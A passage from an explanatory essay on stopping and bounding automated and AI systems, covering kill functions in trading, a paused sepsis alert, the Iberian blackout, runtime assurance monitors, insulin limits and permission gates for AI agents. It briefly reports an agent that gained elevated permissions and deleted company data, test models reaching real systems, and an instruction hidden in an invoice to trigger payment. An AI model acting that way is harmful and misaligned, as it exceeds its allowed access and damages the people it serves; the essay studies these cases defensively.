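The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) sets technical standards under MiFID II, the EU's main law on financial markets. Article 12 requires firms that use trading algorithms to have "kill functionality". A firm must be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on any or all of the trading venues it is connected to, including orders from individual traders, trading desks and clients.

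The firm must also be able to identify which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, is responsible for each order. It can then stop one faulty algorithm without cancelling everyone's orders, and a regulator can later trace each order to those responsible. During the incident, Knight's staff could not quickly tell where the unwanted shares had come from, because the account where they accumulated also held positions from other sources.

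*Kill functionality* (2017), from the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), addresses whether firms must connect their systems so that a single button cancels every order in every type of asset. Its answer focuses on the requirement that firms be able to cancel any or all outstanding orders immediately in an emergency.

Trading venues must have their own kill function under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017). A venue must be able to cancel a member's orders if the member asks because it is technically unable to cancel them itself, for example because its systems have frozen. The venue must also be able to cancel orders if the order book contains erroneous duplicates, or after the venue or a regulator has ordered a suspension.

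Cancelling unexecuted orders would have been of limited help to Knight, because many of its orders became trades almost at once and cancellation does not undo a trade. The router would also have kept sending new orders until somebody disconnected it. To halt fully, a firm must be able both to cancel its orders and to stop the algorithm that sends them.

### A sepsis alert and a change of patients

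Hospitals have halted AI too. Hundreds of US hospitals use the Epic Sepsis Model to assess patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection for which early treatment saves lives. The model gives each patient a score and alerts staff when the score is high. In April 2020, three to four weeks after its first patient with COVID-19, the University of Michigan paused the alerts because nurses had reported getting too many.

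*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the three weeks before each health system's first COVID-19 case with the three weeks after it. The number of patients in hospital fell by 35%, but daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363. The share of patients who set off an alert rose from 9% to 21%.

The model may have been as accurate as before. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, and Wong and colleagues did not measure how many alerts were correct. They point out that even accurate alerts can be disruptive when staff are short, and that hospitals had designed their sepsis response for bacterial infections, not a new virus. Michigan therefore had reason to pause the alerts before anyone knew whether the model was wrong. The safe state was simple because clinicians could look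 for sepsis without the software.

Their weekly figures can show whether a numerical trigger would have acted sooner than the nurses' complaints. In the eight weeks before the first COVID-19 case, an average of 9.0% of patients set off an alert each day. The weekly figures had a standard deviation, a measure of their usual variation, of 0.43 percentage points. A common rule of thumb puts the trigger three standard deviations above the average:

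$$9.0+3\times0.43\approx10.3\%$$

| Pause for review if the weekly share exceeds | False triggers in the eight weeks before the first case | Days from the first case to the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 9.5% | 2 | 13 |
| 10.3% | 0 | 13 |
| 12% | 0 | 20 |
| 20% | 0 | 27 |

The 10.3% trigger would have prompted a review one to two weeks before Michigan's pause. Lowering it to 9.5% would have gained no time and caused two needless reviews. But the figures combine 24 hospitals, which smooths out much of the variation. In a single hospital with 400 patients, chance alone would typically move the daily share by about 1.4 points, so the same rule would put a daily trigger at around 13%. Copying a threshold from another hospital would also be unwise. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer version of the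 model at four health systems. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan needed an alert threshold of 14 on the model's 100-point scale, while Emory Healthcare in Georgia needed 37.

### What a false alarm costs

The newer sepsis model's results also show why alarms for rare events are so often false. At Michigan, about 41 of every 1,000 hospital visits in the study involved sepsis. At the 60% threshold, the model flagged about 25 of these and about 163 of the 959 visits without sepsis, so only 13% of the flagged visits were true cases. At the other three health systems, the figure was between 20% and 26%.

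A trigger for halting an AI system can also produce mostly false alarms, because serious faults are usually rare. Staff who have seen many false alarms may start to ignore them, as Knight's staff ignored their emails. Each unnecessary halt also removes whatever benefit the system was providing. When the newer sepsis model was right, its alert typically came between 1.4 and 7.1 hours before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis, so switching it off could delay treatment for some patients. Michigan probably lost less by halting the original model in 2020, since that model was less accurate than the newer one at every site in the later study.

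Whether a halt is worthwhile depends on how the two costs compare. Let $C$ be the cost of stopping, $L$ the loss from letting a real fault continue for the same period, and $p$ the chance that the fault is real. If stopping prevents the whole loss, it is worthwhile when

$$p>\frac{C}{L}$$

Ten minutes of the fault in Knight's router cost about $100 million. If disconnecting the router for ten minutes would have cost $1 million in lost business, it would have made sense to disconnect it when staff thought there was more than a 1% chance of a serious fault, even though up to 99 in 100 such stops would be unnecessary. Turning off an alert that helps patients does more harm relative to the harm it could prevent, so the hospital should want stronger evidence before turning it off.

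An organisation can make false alarms less disruptive by making halts smaller and easier to reverse. While somebody investigates, it could stop one algorithm or, in one ward, use the system only for advice. It can also let a system run without acting on its output. When the four health systems introduced the newer sepsis model, they kept calculating the old model's scores but stopped using them to send alerts. A hospital could do the same with a halted model and use the results to decide when to restart it.

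### The Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost their electricity supply. Automatic protections acted within seconds but failed to prevent the blackout, which makes it a good test case for stopping a running system in critical infrastructure. No AI failure is known to have been involved, and the Government of Spain (2025) reported no evidence of a cyberattack.

The timetable combines the Spanish government's findings with those of an expert panel set up by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators. ENTSO-E published the panel's findings in *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) and lists the dates of the panel's reports in *28 April 2025 Blackout*.

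| Time or date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | Plants producing 355 megawatts disconnect in Granada |
| 12:33:16 | Another 727 megawatts disconnect in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | Another 928 megawatts disconnect across five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | The frequency falls, Spain and Portugal lose step with the rest of Europe, and load shedding starts |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect |
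| 12:33:30 | The system collapses |
| 17 June 2025 | The Spanish government presents its report |
| 3 October 2025 | The expert panel publishes the sequence of events |
| 20 March 2026 | The panel publishes its analysis of the causes |

The collapse took 33 seconds from the first of these disconnections, and investigators needed almost 11 months to explain it fully. Modern Power Systems, a trade magazine, noted that the reasons for two of the early disconnections were still unknown after the October report. The panel of 49 experts made recommendations that may prevent another blackout, but it left questions of liability to the national authorities.

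Load shedding is the grid's own emergency measure, which cuts off some customers to bring demand back into line with supply. Europe's electricity alternates at 50 hertz, and the frequency falls when customers use more power than generators supply. If it falls too far, more generators disconnect to avoid damage. Automatic devices therefore shed load when the frequency reaches preset levels. In Spain and Portugal, they disconnected large pumps first and then parts of the local networks. By then the frequency had dropped to 48 hertz, according to ENTSO-E (2025).

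Nobody could have approved these cuts one by one in the time available. People had decided beforehand which customers to disconnect and at what grid frequency, and they can be asked to justify that plan. This is more realistic accountability than asking an operator to justify a two-second decision.

The plan was meant for a shortage of power, but this blackout began with excessive voltage. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, reported that load shedding on its own network worked correctly but that the defences could not contain an incident of this kind. Modern Power Systems' account of the Spanish investigation says that load shedding may even have made the blackout worse. Disconnecting customers reduces the load on power lines, and lightly loaded lines push voltage up. A halt can therefore work as designed and still worsen a failure that its designers did not foresee. ENTSO-E's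 panel recommends updating the defence plans to deal with rapid changes in voltage.

Manual controls were too slow in the blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025. Spain had shunt reactors, which can lower the voltage, but operators had to connect them by hand. At 12:32 about 58% of their capacity was connected, and there was no time to connect the rest. An automatic halt can also be too slow if its trigger has a long waiting time. *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL* (2026), which reposts an extract from the panel's report, notes that the voltage in Spain was more than 10% above its reference level for 16 seconds. The European scale for classifying incidents counts high voltage as a violation only after 30 seconds. That scale is for reporting, not protection, but an automatic halt with the same waiting time would not have acted.

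The Spanish government found that earlier action to control the voltage could have avoided the point of no return. There had been signs of instability since the morning, and the operator had ordered another power station to connect in the south, but connecting it took an hour and a half. The most useful trigger would probably have acted on those early signs, while there was still time for a person to decide.

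### When stopping does harm

Some AI systems control equipment that cannot safely be switched off. If an AI system adjusts the pressure of a patient's ventilator, switching off the ventilator could kill the patient. The hospital has to be able to stop the software while the ventilator keeps running on the last settings a clinician approved, with an alarm that calls someone to the bedside. Those settings are safe only for a while, because the patient's condition may change, so a clinician who can still set a ventilator without the software has to be nearby to take over. A hospital that has cut those staff because the AI works well may no longer be able to stop it safely.

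Halts can also reinforce one another. In Spain, generators disconnected when the voltage became too high, which protected the equipment but pushed the voltage up further and made other generators disconnect. Some of these disconnections were within the permitted limits, but others apparently were not. Something similar could happen in a market if many firms' algorithms stopped buying when prices fell by the same amount. With fewer buyers, prices would fall further and set off more halts, even though each firm could defend its own trigger as prudent.

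A single firm can't fix this because it doesn't know its competitors' triggers. A regulator or trading venue can collect them, look for thresholds that many firms share, and require some firms to act earlier or more gradually. It can also pause the whole market so firms don't have to withdraw one after another. For the power grid, ENTSO-E's panel similarly recommends changing generators' protection settings, including those of small units such as household solar panels.

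AI creates a newer version of this risk because many organisations rely on the same few providers. On 23 July 2026, US lawmakers introduced a bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act, which would give the federal government explicit authority to slow or shut down AI models. Gartner's *The U.S. Kill Switch Act Demands Vendor-Agnostic Agentic AI* (2026) warns that business processes could collapse if a provider is forced offline, and advises companies not to depend on a single provider. If several hospitals used the same dosing model, a government order to stop it could affect all of them at once, including those where it was working well, so each would need its own safe state.

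### Stopping AI agents

An AI agent can be difficult to switch off. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that powerful AI systems run across many computers, so they have no single off switch. Companies are therefore experimenting with several layers of defence that detect suspicious behaviour, stop the agents and shut down the resources they need. A bank or hospital usually has an easier task, because it can withdraw the agent's passwords and permissions. The agent then cannot reach patient records or payments, even if the model continues to run on the provider's servers.

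Many organisations do not seem ready to stop an AI system quickly. In ISACA's *Preview of AI Pulse Poll 2026* (2026), a survey of more than 3,400 professionals in fields such as IT audit and cybersecurity, 56% did not know how quickly their organisation could halt an AI system after a security incident. IDM's *Most AI Initiatives miss Expected ROI* (2026) adds that 39% did not know whether a documented shutdown process existed. Among European respondents, only 21% said they could stop a system within half an hour (ISACA, 2026), long enough to lose about $300 million at Knight's rate of loss.

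Respondents who did not know how fast they could halt a system may still have been able to halt it, and some may not have known because they had other duties. But in an emergency, the people on duty need to know how fast they can halt it. In comments published by ISACA (2026), a cybersecurity specialist recommends settling who has the authority to decide, what the fallback is and how to escalate a problem, and testing the procedure. Knight had not settled any of these points for its router.

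People who use agents every day already seem to rely more on interrupting them than on approving each step. Anthropic studied millions of interactions, including with its coding agent Claude Code. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users let the agent work alone for longer but interrupted it more often when something looked unusual. The increase in interruptions was modest, according to The Decoder. Software developers can usually interrupt an agent effectively because they understand the task and can often undo its changes. A clerk supervising an agent that handles insurance claims may not understand the task as well or be able to undo what the agent has done.

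People who must approve a system's actions can easily start doing so out of habit. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approved 97% of the agent's requests for permission. Most of these were probably for safe, routine commands, but the company also took the figure as a sign of habitual approval. In August 2026 it made a mode that lets the agent work for longer without interruption the default for several plans, and said this matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested. Anthropic has an interest in these results because it sells the product, and results from coding do not show that the same would hold for drug orders. They do suggest that a person who approves nearly everything cannot be relied on to stop a system.

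Companies do stop AI agents after deploying them. University of Georgia's *Three in four large enterprises have rolled back AI agents* describes a survey of 2,527 senior decision-makers by Sinch, a communications company with a commercial interest in the subject. The survey found that 74% of enterprises had rolled back or shut down an agent that dealt with customers. The figure was 81% among those with the most mature governance, perhaps because they were better at noticing faults. The most common reason was exposure of customer data, but in 16% of cases the company could not diagnose what had gone wrong and stopped the agent anyway, as Knight should have done.

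Stopping an agent partway through a task can create a new problem. If an agent is replacing one of a patient's drugs with another, and somebody stops it after it cancels the old prescription but before it orders the new one, the patient may receive neither. NHI Mgmt Group's *What breaks when organisations use a kill switch for AI agent governance?* warns that a kill switch can lose the context of unfinished work and cause a second incident. The industry group recommends staged containment, which narrows the agent's access while keeping essential work going. The hospital could prevent the agent from starting new tasks, have a pharmacist complete the open ones, and then withdraw the agent's remaining access. It would be better still to build the prescribing system so that the cancellation and the new order take effect together or not at all.

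An agent may act too quickly for staged containment to work. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Your company's AI could delete everything in 9 seconds*, reports that an agent at a real company gained elevated permissions and deleted company data in nine seconds. A person would have struggled to read an alert, understand it and act on it in that time. An automatic halt might have saved some of the data if a monitoring system had identified the deletion as wrong while it was under way, but anything already deleted would have had to be restored from a backup.

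## Limits on what a system may do, set before it acts

Stopping a faulty system prevents further wrong decisions, but it comes too late to prevent the first one. If dosing software sends a tenfold dose straight to an infusion pump, that dose alone may kill the patient, and stopping the software five minutes later protects only the next patient. The same is true of a large payment to a fraudster, or a command that raises the pressure in a gas pipe until it bursts.

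Cases like these call for a bound, such as a maximum dose that the pump itself enforces.

### Taking over while there is still time

A fixed maximum suits a dose, because each dose is a separate action. Moving equipment is harder to bound, because it can be within its limits when it is already too late to keep it there. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car two feet from a wall, travelling at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit anything, but no driver could stop it in time. They therefore distinguish the states that satisfy a limit now from the safe set, the smaller group of states in which the system can continue to satisfy it.

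Runtime assurance keeps a system inside its safe set. One common design, the Simplex architecture, combines an untrusted controller, which may be a neural network, with a runtime monitor and a simple backup controller that engineers have verified. At each step:

1. The untrusted controller proposes an action.
2. The monitor predicts the state that this action would produce.
3. If the backup controller could still keep the system safe from that state, the action takes effect unchanged.
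4. Otherwise, the backup controller takes over.

*A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) expresses this as a single rule, here in slightly simplified notation:

$$u_{\text{act}}=\begin{cases}u_{\text{des}} & \text{if } \phi(x,u_{\text{des}})\in C_S\\ u_{\text{b}} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The current state is $x$, the proposed action is $u_{\text{des}}$ and the backup action is $u_{\text{b}}$. The function $\phi$ predicts the state one time step later, $C_S$ is the safe set, and $u_{\text{act}}$ is the action that reaches the equipment.

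Suppose an AI system fills a fuel tank that must never be more than 95% full. The level can rise by at most 2 percentage points a second, the monitor checks it every second, and the inlet valve takes 4 seconds to close. In the worst case, fuel flows at full speed until the valve is shut, so the level rises 8 points after the monitor orders it to close. It can also rise 2 points between one check and the next. The monitor must therefore take over at

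$$95-2\times(1+4)=85\%$$

If a reading is just under 85%, the monitor can wait, because the next reading will be below 87% and the tank will still end up below 95%. At 85% or more, the monitor closes the valve. It does this even if the AI system correctly explains that a tanker lorry is about to draw off fuel, because the monitor uses only the level, the speed of filling and the two delays.

The takeover point depends on the equipment as much as on the limit:

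| Change to the example | Level at which the monitor must take over |
|---|---|
| None | 85% |
| The valve closes in 1 second | 91% |
| The monitor checks every 5 seconds | 77% |
| The sensor may read 3 points too low | 82% |

Engineers can also let the monitor act later if they know more about how the valve closes. If they can show that the flow falls steadily to zero while the valve closes, only 4 more points of fuel can enter during those 4 seconds, and the monitor can wait until 89%. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that an untrusted controller's freedom depends on how tightly engineers can certify the region in which the backup is safe.

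Engineers also have to decide when the AI system gets control back. If it regains control as soon as the level drops below 85%, the valve may open and close repeatedly around that point. Hobbs and colleagues describe a latched design, in which the backup keeps control until a separate condition is met. For the tank, that condition could be the level falling to 70% or an operator inspecting it.

Runtime assurance is attractive for AI mainly because engineers verify the monitor and the backup instead of the model. According to Hobbs and colleagues, this work gets no harder as the main controller, here the model, grows more complex, and engineers don't have to repeat it when that controller changes. A gas plant could replace its model every month and keep the same 85% rule. Hobbs and colleagues still advise against using runtime assurance as a substitute for any confidence in the main controller.

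*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) relaxes the design further by replacing advance verification of the backup with checks while the system runs, so the backup can also be a neural network. In a case study of groups of F-16 fighter aircraft, the checks provably prevented collisions even though the networks occasionally produced unsafe commands.

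Real F-16s carry a related system that protects them from human error. In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a tight turn, and the aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A cockpit warning sounded and the instructor shouted over the radio three times, but the student could not respond. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System then rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Hobbs and colleagues point out that the same design works whether the untrusted controller is a person or a program.

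### Credit and size limits on trades

Stockbrokers in the United States have had to use bounds for more than a decade. The Market Access Rule, formally Rule 15c3-5, covers brokers that can trade directly on an exchange or alternative trading system, including those that provide this access to customers, as the SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010) explains. Under the text in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), a broker's controls must be reasonably designed to reject:

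- orders that would exceed preset credit or capital thresholds, for each customer and for the broker as a whole
- orders outside appropriate limits on price or size, either one at a time or over a short period
- orders that appear to be duplicates

A limit on single orders would not be enough, because an algorithm that may send orders of up to $5,000 can still commit $10 million by sending 2,000 of them. A threshold on the total prevents this because the broker's system counts every order towards the total and rejects any order that would take it over the threshold.

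The financial limits must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", so a hedge fund that trades through the broker cannot raise its own limit when its algorithm reaches that limit. The broker may delegate some regulatory checks to a customer that is itself a registered broker and knows the final customer better, but the original broker keeps overall responsibility.

The rule also holds specific people accountable. The broker must review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify annually that they comply with the rule. A regulator can ask that executive why a limit was $10 million rather than $1 million without either of them needing to know how the algorithm picks its trades.

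A limit has to be low enough to matter and connected to something that blocks orders. If a firm normally trades $5 million a day, a $5 billion threshold has no practical effect. The SEC brought its case against Knight Capital under this rule after a $2 million limit on one of the firm's accounts had not stopped any orders. More recently, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers, found firms that had set unreasonable capital and credit thresholds and had not documented why they considered them reasonable, according to FindKnowDo's *FINRA Highlights Compliance Focus for 2026*.

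### Limits on an insulin pump

People with type 1 diabetes need insulin to live, but an overdose can be fatal. Many use automated systems in which a sensor under the skin measures glucose, a controller predicts how the level will change and a pump delivers insulin. One of these systems, Omnipod 5, recalculates delivery every five minutes, according to the FDA summary that Innolitics republishes. That is 288 decisions a day, too many for the patient or a doctor to approve individually.

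These systems limit what the controller can do with a single prediction. *One Year Real-World Use of the Control-IQ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop Technology* describes the rules of a competing product. Control-IQ predicts the patient's glucose level 30 minutes ahead and stops the background flow of insulin if the prediction is below 70 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). If the prediction is above 180 mg/dL, it calculates the correction dose that would bring the patient down to 110 mg/dL but delivers only 60% of it, at most once an hour.

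In a simplified example, one unit of insulin lowers a patient's glucose by 50 mg/dL, and the controller predicts a level of 260 because the sensor is reading too high. The full correction would be 3 units, but the 60% rule limits the dose to 1.8. If the true level would have been 160, the full dose would lower it to 10, which no one could be expected to survive. The reduced dose would lower it to 70, the edge of the low range. The hourly limit then gives the patient time to notice that something is wrong before another automatic correction.

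Other products cap the total correction over a set period. The MiniMed 780G can correct every five minutes, but its automatic corrections may not exceed 8% of the patient's total daily dose in 45 minutes, according to *Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Pediatric Type 1 Diabetes*. For someone who uses 40 units a day, that is 3.2 units.

The designers also had to decide what the controller does when it has no data. If Omnipod 5 receives no sensor readings for 20 minutes, it delivers no more than the background insulin that the patient or doctor programmed beforehand. Control-IQ also returns to the patient's preset profile after 20 minutes. *Assessing the efficacy, safety and utility of 6-month day-and-night automated closed-loop insulin*, a trial protocol for another system, describes a pump that does so within 30 minutes. The safe state here is a low, steady dose, because stopping insulin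 altogether would eventually harm the patient too.

The US regulation *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (FDA, 2022) requires this kind of planning. Manufacturers must show that therapy stays safe when the controller loses contact with the sensor or pump, and that the controller keeps operating safely when it receives data outside the specified range. Unless the FDA agrees to an alternative, the controller may take readings only from a type of glucose monitor the agency has cleared for this use, and may command only cleared pumps.

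Patients have benefited from these systems even with the bounds in place. In the Omnipod 5 trial, 240 people used the system after a period of standard therapy. The share of time their glucose was between 70 and 180 mg/dL rose by 15.6 percentage points among children, or about 3.7 hours a day, and by 9.3 points among adolescents and adults. There were three cases of severe low glucose, and the investigators attributed none of them to the system. The trial did not compare versions with and without the limits, so it does not show how many overdoses the limits prevented.

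A dose limit can fail if it relies on the same data as the dose. If somebody records a baby's weight as 70 kg instead of 7 kg, and the infusion pump calculates its maximum dose from that weight, the maximum will also be ten times too high and the pump will allow the tenfold dose. A fixed maximum for every pump on the infant ward would stop it. A fixed limit still has to suit the patient. *Novel Bluetooth-Enabled Tubeless Insulin Pump* describes a pump whose largest permitted single dose can be set anywhere from 0.05 to 30 units, so the limit protects a small child only if somebody has set it low enough.

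### Deciding in advance how a model may change

A hospital may test an AI system thoroughly and then receive an update that behaves differently. Device makers in the United States can ask the FDA to authorise a predetermined change control plan, which sets limits on future versions of the model rather than on its individual outputs. Congress gave these plans a legal basis in December 2022, and the current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

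The FDA recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, set out how they will be developed, validated and released, and assess their benefits and risks. Suppose a company makes software that detects strokes on brain scans. Its plan might allow retraining on scans from new hospitals, as long as each new version finds at least 95% of the strokes in a fixed set of test scans and raises no more false alarms than the old one. The company could then release any version that meets both conditions without asking the FDA again, but could not release one that fails either.

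The company still needs a new submission to make a change outside the plan or depart from the plan's protocol, as the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) explains. Plans can also cover models that update themselves automatically, which would otherwise be difficult to supervise because there may be no moment when an engineer decides to release a new version.

Under the plan, the company and the regulator agree to the test before either knows the result. Without such a plan, a company that improves its model may have to choose between delaying a useful update and arguing that the change is too minor to report. But a model that passes the test can still be wrong about a particular patient, so the hospital also needs limits on the actions each output can trigger.

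### Safety systems separate from the AI

Oil refineries, chemical works and gas plants had independent protective systems long before they had AI. A safety-instrumented system has its own sensor, logic unit and valve or switch. It does not intervene while the plant runs normally. If the pressure passes a set value, the system shuts the valve, whatever the ordinary control system is doing.

IEC 61511, the international standard for automatic safety systems in the process industries, grades each protective function by how reliably it acts when needed. At the second of its four levels, a function must work more than 99% of the times it is needed. If an AI controller would otherwise overfill a tank once every ten years, such a function would reduce this to less than once every 1,000 years.

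That calculation assumes that the controller and the protective system do not fail together. If they share a level sensor that sticks once every 50 years and makes a full tank look half empty, the AI system keeps filling and the protective system does not intervene. The tank then overflows roughly once every 48 years, almost always because of the sensor. A better AI model or a more reliable logic unit would hardly change that figure, but a separate sensor would. This is why the standard strongly emphasizes keeping protective functions independent of ordinary control.

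On 3 December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and partner agencies in the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, guidance on using AI in equipment that controls physical processes. It states that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings, because such AI may be unreliable and can invent plausible but false information.

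Under the guidance, plants can still use some AI. Simple predictive models already run on some local controllers, and CISA expects language models to be used mainly in business systems, working on data exported from the plant. It recommends exporting that data without giving the AI a permanent connection back into the plant. An AI system on the business network might then give managers bad advice about the gas valve, but it would have no way to move the valve.

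For AI that controls equipment, CISA advises operators to set safe operating bounds, define thresholds at which the plant returns to conventional automation or manual control, and limit active control without a human in the loop. A person cannot approve a valve command that must take effect within five seconds, so in such cases safety must depend mostly on the thresholds. CISA also warns that staff who rely on AI may lose the skills needed to take over manually.

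CISA encourages operators to explore tools that make AI decisions easier to understand, but says it is unclear whether these would be adequate for operational technology. A plant that follows this guidance would not rely on explanations for safety. However, the guidance is voluntary, and CISA notes in it that most international technical standards for AI cover office and business systems rather than plants.

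### Permissions for AI agents

The obvious place to limit an AI agent is between its model and its tools, such as programs that send payments or edit patient records. *ActGov* (2026) describes a system that intercepts each request to use a tool and checks first whether it is within the minimum permissions the task needs, then whether it breaks any security rule. A request takes effect only if it passes both checks. For example, an agent asked to summarise invoices would have no permission to pay them, even if someone had hidden an instruction to do so in an invoice.

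Some requests are neither clearly acceptable nor clearly forbidden. *Agentao* (2026) gives each one of three results: allow it, ask a person, or deny it. A bank might set up a payment agent like this:

| Proposed action | Result |
|---|---|
| Pay €800 to a supplier on the approved list | Allow |
| Pay €800 to a new supplier | Ask a person |
| Make a payment that would take the day's total above €10,000 | Deny |
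| Add a supplier to the list or change a limit | Deny |

*Agentao* applies certain hard limits before it considers ordinary rules, so a broad permission such as "allow all payments to approved suppliers" cannot override the daily cap. The cap also makes the worst case easy to calculate. If staff check the account every three days, a faulty agent can lose at most €30,000 between checks.

Asking a person for approval works only for a small share of requests, because a bank clerk who receives hundreds a day may start approving them out of habit. It is better to reserve human approval for unusual and high-stakes actions and use fixed rules for the rest.

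Checks on single actions can miss harm that builds up over several steps. For example, one agent might read a confidential medical file and pass a summary to another agent, which emails it. Each step is permitted, but together they leak confidential information. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) presents FORGE, a system that tracks where information came from, including across several agents. A rule can then forbid any email that contains material derived from a medical file, however many steps lie between them.

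The component that enforces the rules can be a conventional program or another language model. *NOMOS* (2026) compares the two in 250 simulated customer-service tasks for an airline. In the first, a language model translates the written policy into rules once, and a conventional program then applies them. In the second, a language model reads the conversation and judges each action that would change a record.

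| | Program applying fixed rules | Language model judging each action |
|---|---|---|
| Model calls during the tasks | 0 | 347 |
| Time per decision | About 3 microseconds | At least one model call |
| Difference in task success | Not significant | Not significant |

At that speed, the program would need about five thousandths of a second to check all 1,801 actions that the researchers replayed. Checking fixed rules therefore adds too little delay to be a reason against using them, even for an agent that could delete a company's data in nine seconds.

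The language model refused 173 of the 347 actions it judged, or about half. That count alone does not show how much harm the refusals prevented or how much legitimate work they obstructed. Preventing harm is not enough to show that a gate works well, since a gate that blocked every action would also do that. Task success was about the same with either method, so the fixed rules do not seem to have obstructed much more useful work than the model did.

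Fixed rules can also help an agent complete its task. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) added small checks on the agent's requests and the state of the database, and found that they improved both safety and task success on one benchmark. This is plausible where a forbidden action, such as cancelling a booking against policy, would have made the task fail. On other tasks, the rules may leave the agent with no permitted way to finish.

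Someone still has to check that the rules express the policy. *NOMOS* reports that two language models translated the same airline policy into different numbers of rules, one producing 10 and the other 14. The agents performed about equally well with either set, but a bank's compliance officer faced with a similar difference should want to know what the extra four rules forbid. Good rules also don't make an agent competent. With the 10 rules in place, the agent completed 47.6% of the tasks on a single attempt, and only 32% on every one of five attempts.

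Telling an agent about a limit does not enforce it. In September 2026 Anthropic described test incidents in which its models had been told they were working in a simulation, but the network did not keep them away from real systems. A hospital that writes "never change a prescription" in an agent's instructions should also withhold the password that would let it do so. FINRA similarly says that brokers' agents may need restricted access to systems, according to Sidley's *FINRA Issues 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025).

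### What a tight limit costs

The AI system in the example can never fill the fuel tank beyond 85%, even though 95% would be safe, so a tenth of the tank's capacity is lost. Insulin limits can stop a controller from supplying enough insulin to some patients, who need far more than usual during an illness, after a fatty meal or in puberty. According to *Safety of User-Initiated Intensification of Insulin Delivery Using Cambridge Hybrid Closed-Loop Algorithm*, these patients have to add doses by hand and risk taking too much. A limit meant to prevent overdoses can thus move the dangerous decision from a controller with fixed limits to a tired parent at night.

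People also switch off protection that gets in their way. During the development of the F-16 system, one pilot said that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to turn it off. The designers therefore ranked doing no harm first, not interfering second and preventing collisions third. To find out what counted as interference, researchers had pilots fly towards the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers then set the system to act with less than 1.5 seconds to spare, by which point an alert pilot would already have pulled up.

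The acceptable number of false blocks depends on what alternative people have. Hobbs and colleagues contrast an aircraft with a lift, whose doors can reopen needlessly many times because passengers can nearly always take the stairs. A bank can hold a suspicious transfer overnight with little inconvenience to most customers. But a hospital pump that blocks an unusually large dose in an emergency may kill the patient, so clinicians need a way to override it. The hospital should require a second clinician for any override, and should log blocked doses to check whether the limit is too tight.

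### Harm within the limits

Bounds cover only the harm that somebody foresaw and found a way to measure. Most runtime monitors for vehicles, for example, look for immediate dangers such as a collision or leaving the road. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that a command can pass such checks and still prevent the vehicle from completing its journey. Similarly, the AI system at the gas plant would stay within the pressure limit if it kept the supply valve shut all winter, but the town would have no heating.

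Limits on actions are particularly weak against failures to act. A maximum dose does not help a patient who gets no insulin, and a cap on payments does not help someone whose benefits never arrive. An organisation can add a minimum, or an alarm when nothing happens for too long, but only if it knows what should have happened. This is fairly easy to know for a town's gas supply, but much harder when software fails to report a cancer.

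Measurement can fail even when the harm is familiar. *A Wearable, Dual Closed‐loop Insulin Delivery System for Precision Diabetes Management* warns that false sensor readings can cause an insulin overdose, and proposes adding a form of insulin that the body releases faster when glucose is actually high. In an early test, glucose stayed in the normal range 98.8% of the time, versus 92.1% for the comparison. The added protection responds to the patient's blood rather than to the sensor, much as a safety-instrumented system has its own sensor. Few decisions outside medicine and engineering allow such a direct second measurement.

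Credit decisions are the hardest of the three cases to limit in advance. A lender might require that no loan exceed €50,000, that an approved model calculate every score, and that staff verify each applicant's identity. Suppose the model refuses 40% of applicants from one ethnic group and 20% of equally creditworthy applicants from other groups. None of these refusals violates the lender's requirements. Refusing a loan is the most cautious action for the bank, so limits designed to prevent reckless lending will never block a refusal.

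The lender could also limit the difference between the groups' refusal rates, if it has the data to calculate them, and suspend the model when the difference exceeds that limit. This would protect later applicants. But if 1,000 people from the first group had already applied, the model would have refused 400 of them, about 200 more than at everyone else's rate, and the lender could not tell from the rates which 200 these were. To find them, someone would have to reopen individual applications and examine why the model refused each one.

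## Records made at the moment of decision

The lender can practically reopen those 400 refusals only if it kept the model and the data the model received for each application. It can then run the applications through a corrected model and see which outcomes change. If it kept only the refusal letters, it would have to collect the data again, and some applicants' finances will have changed since the original decision.

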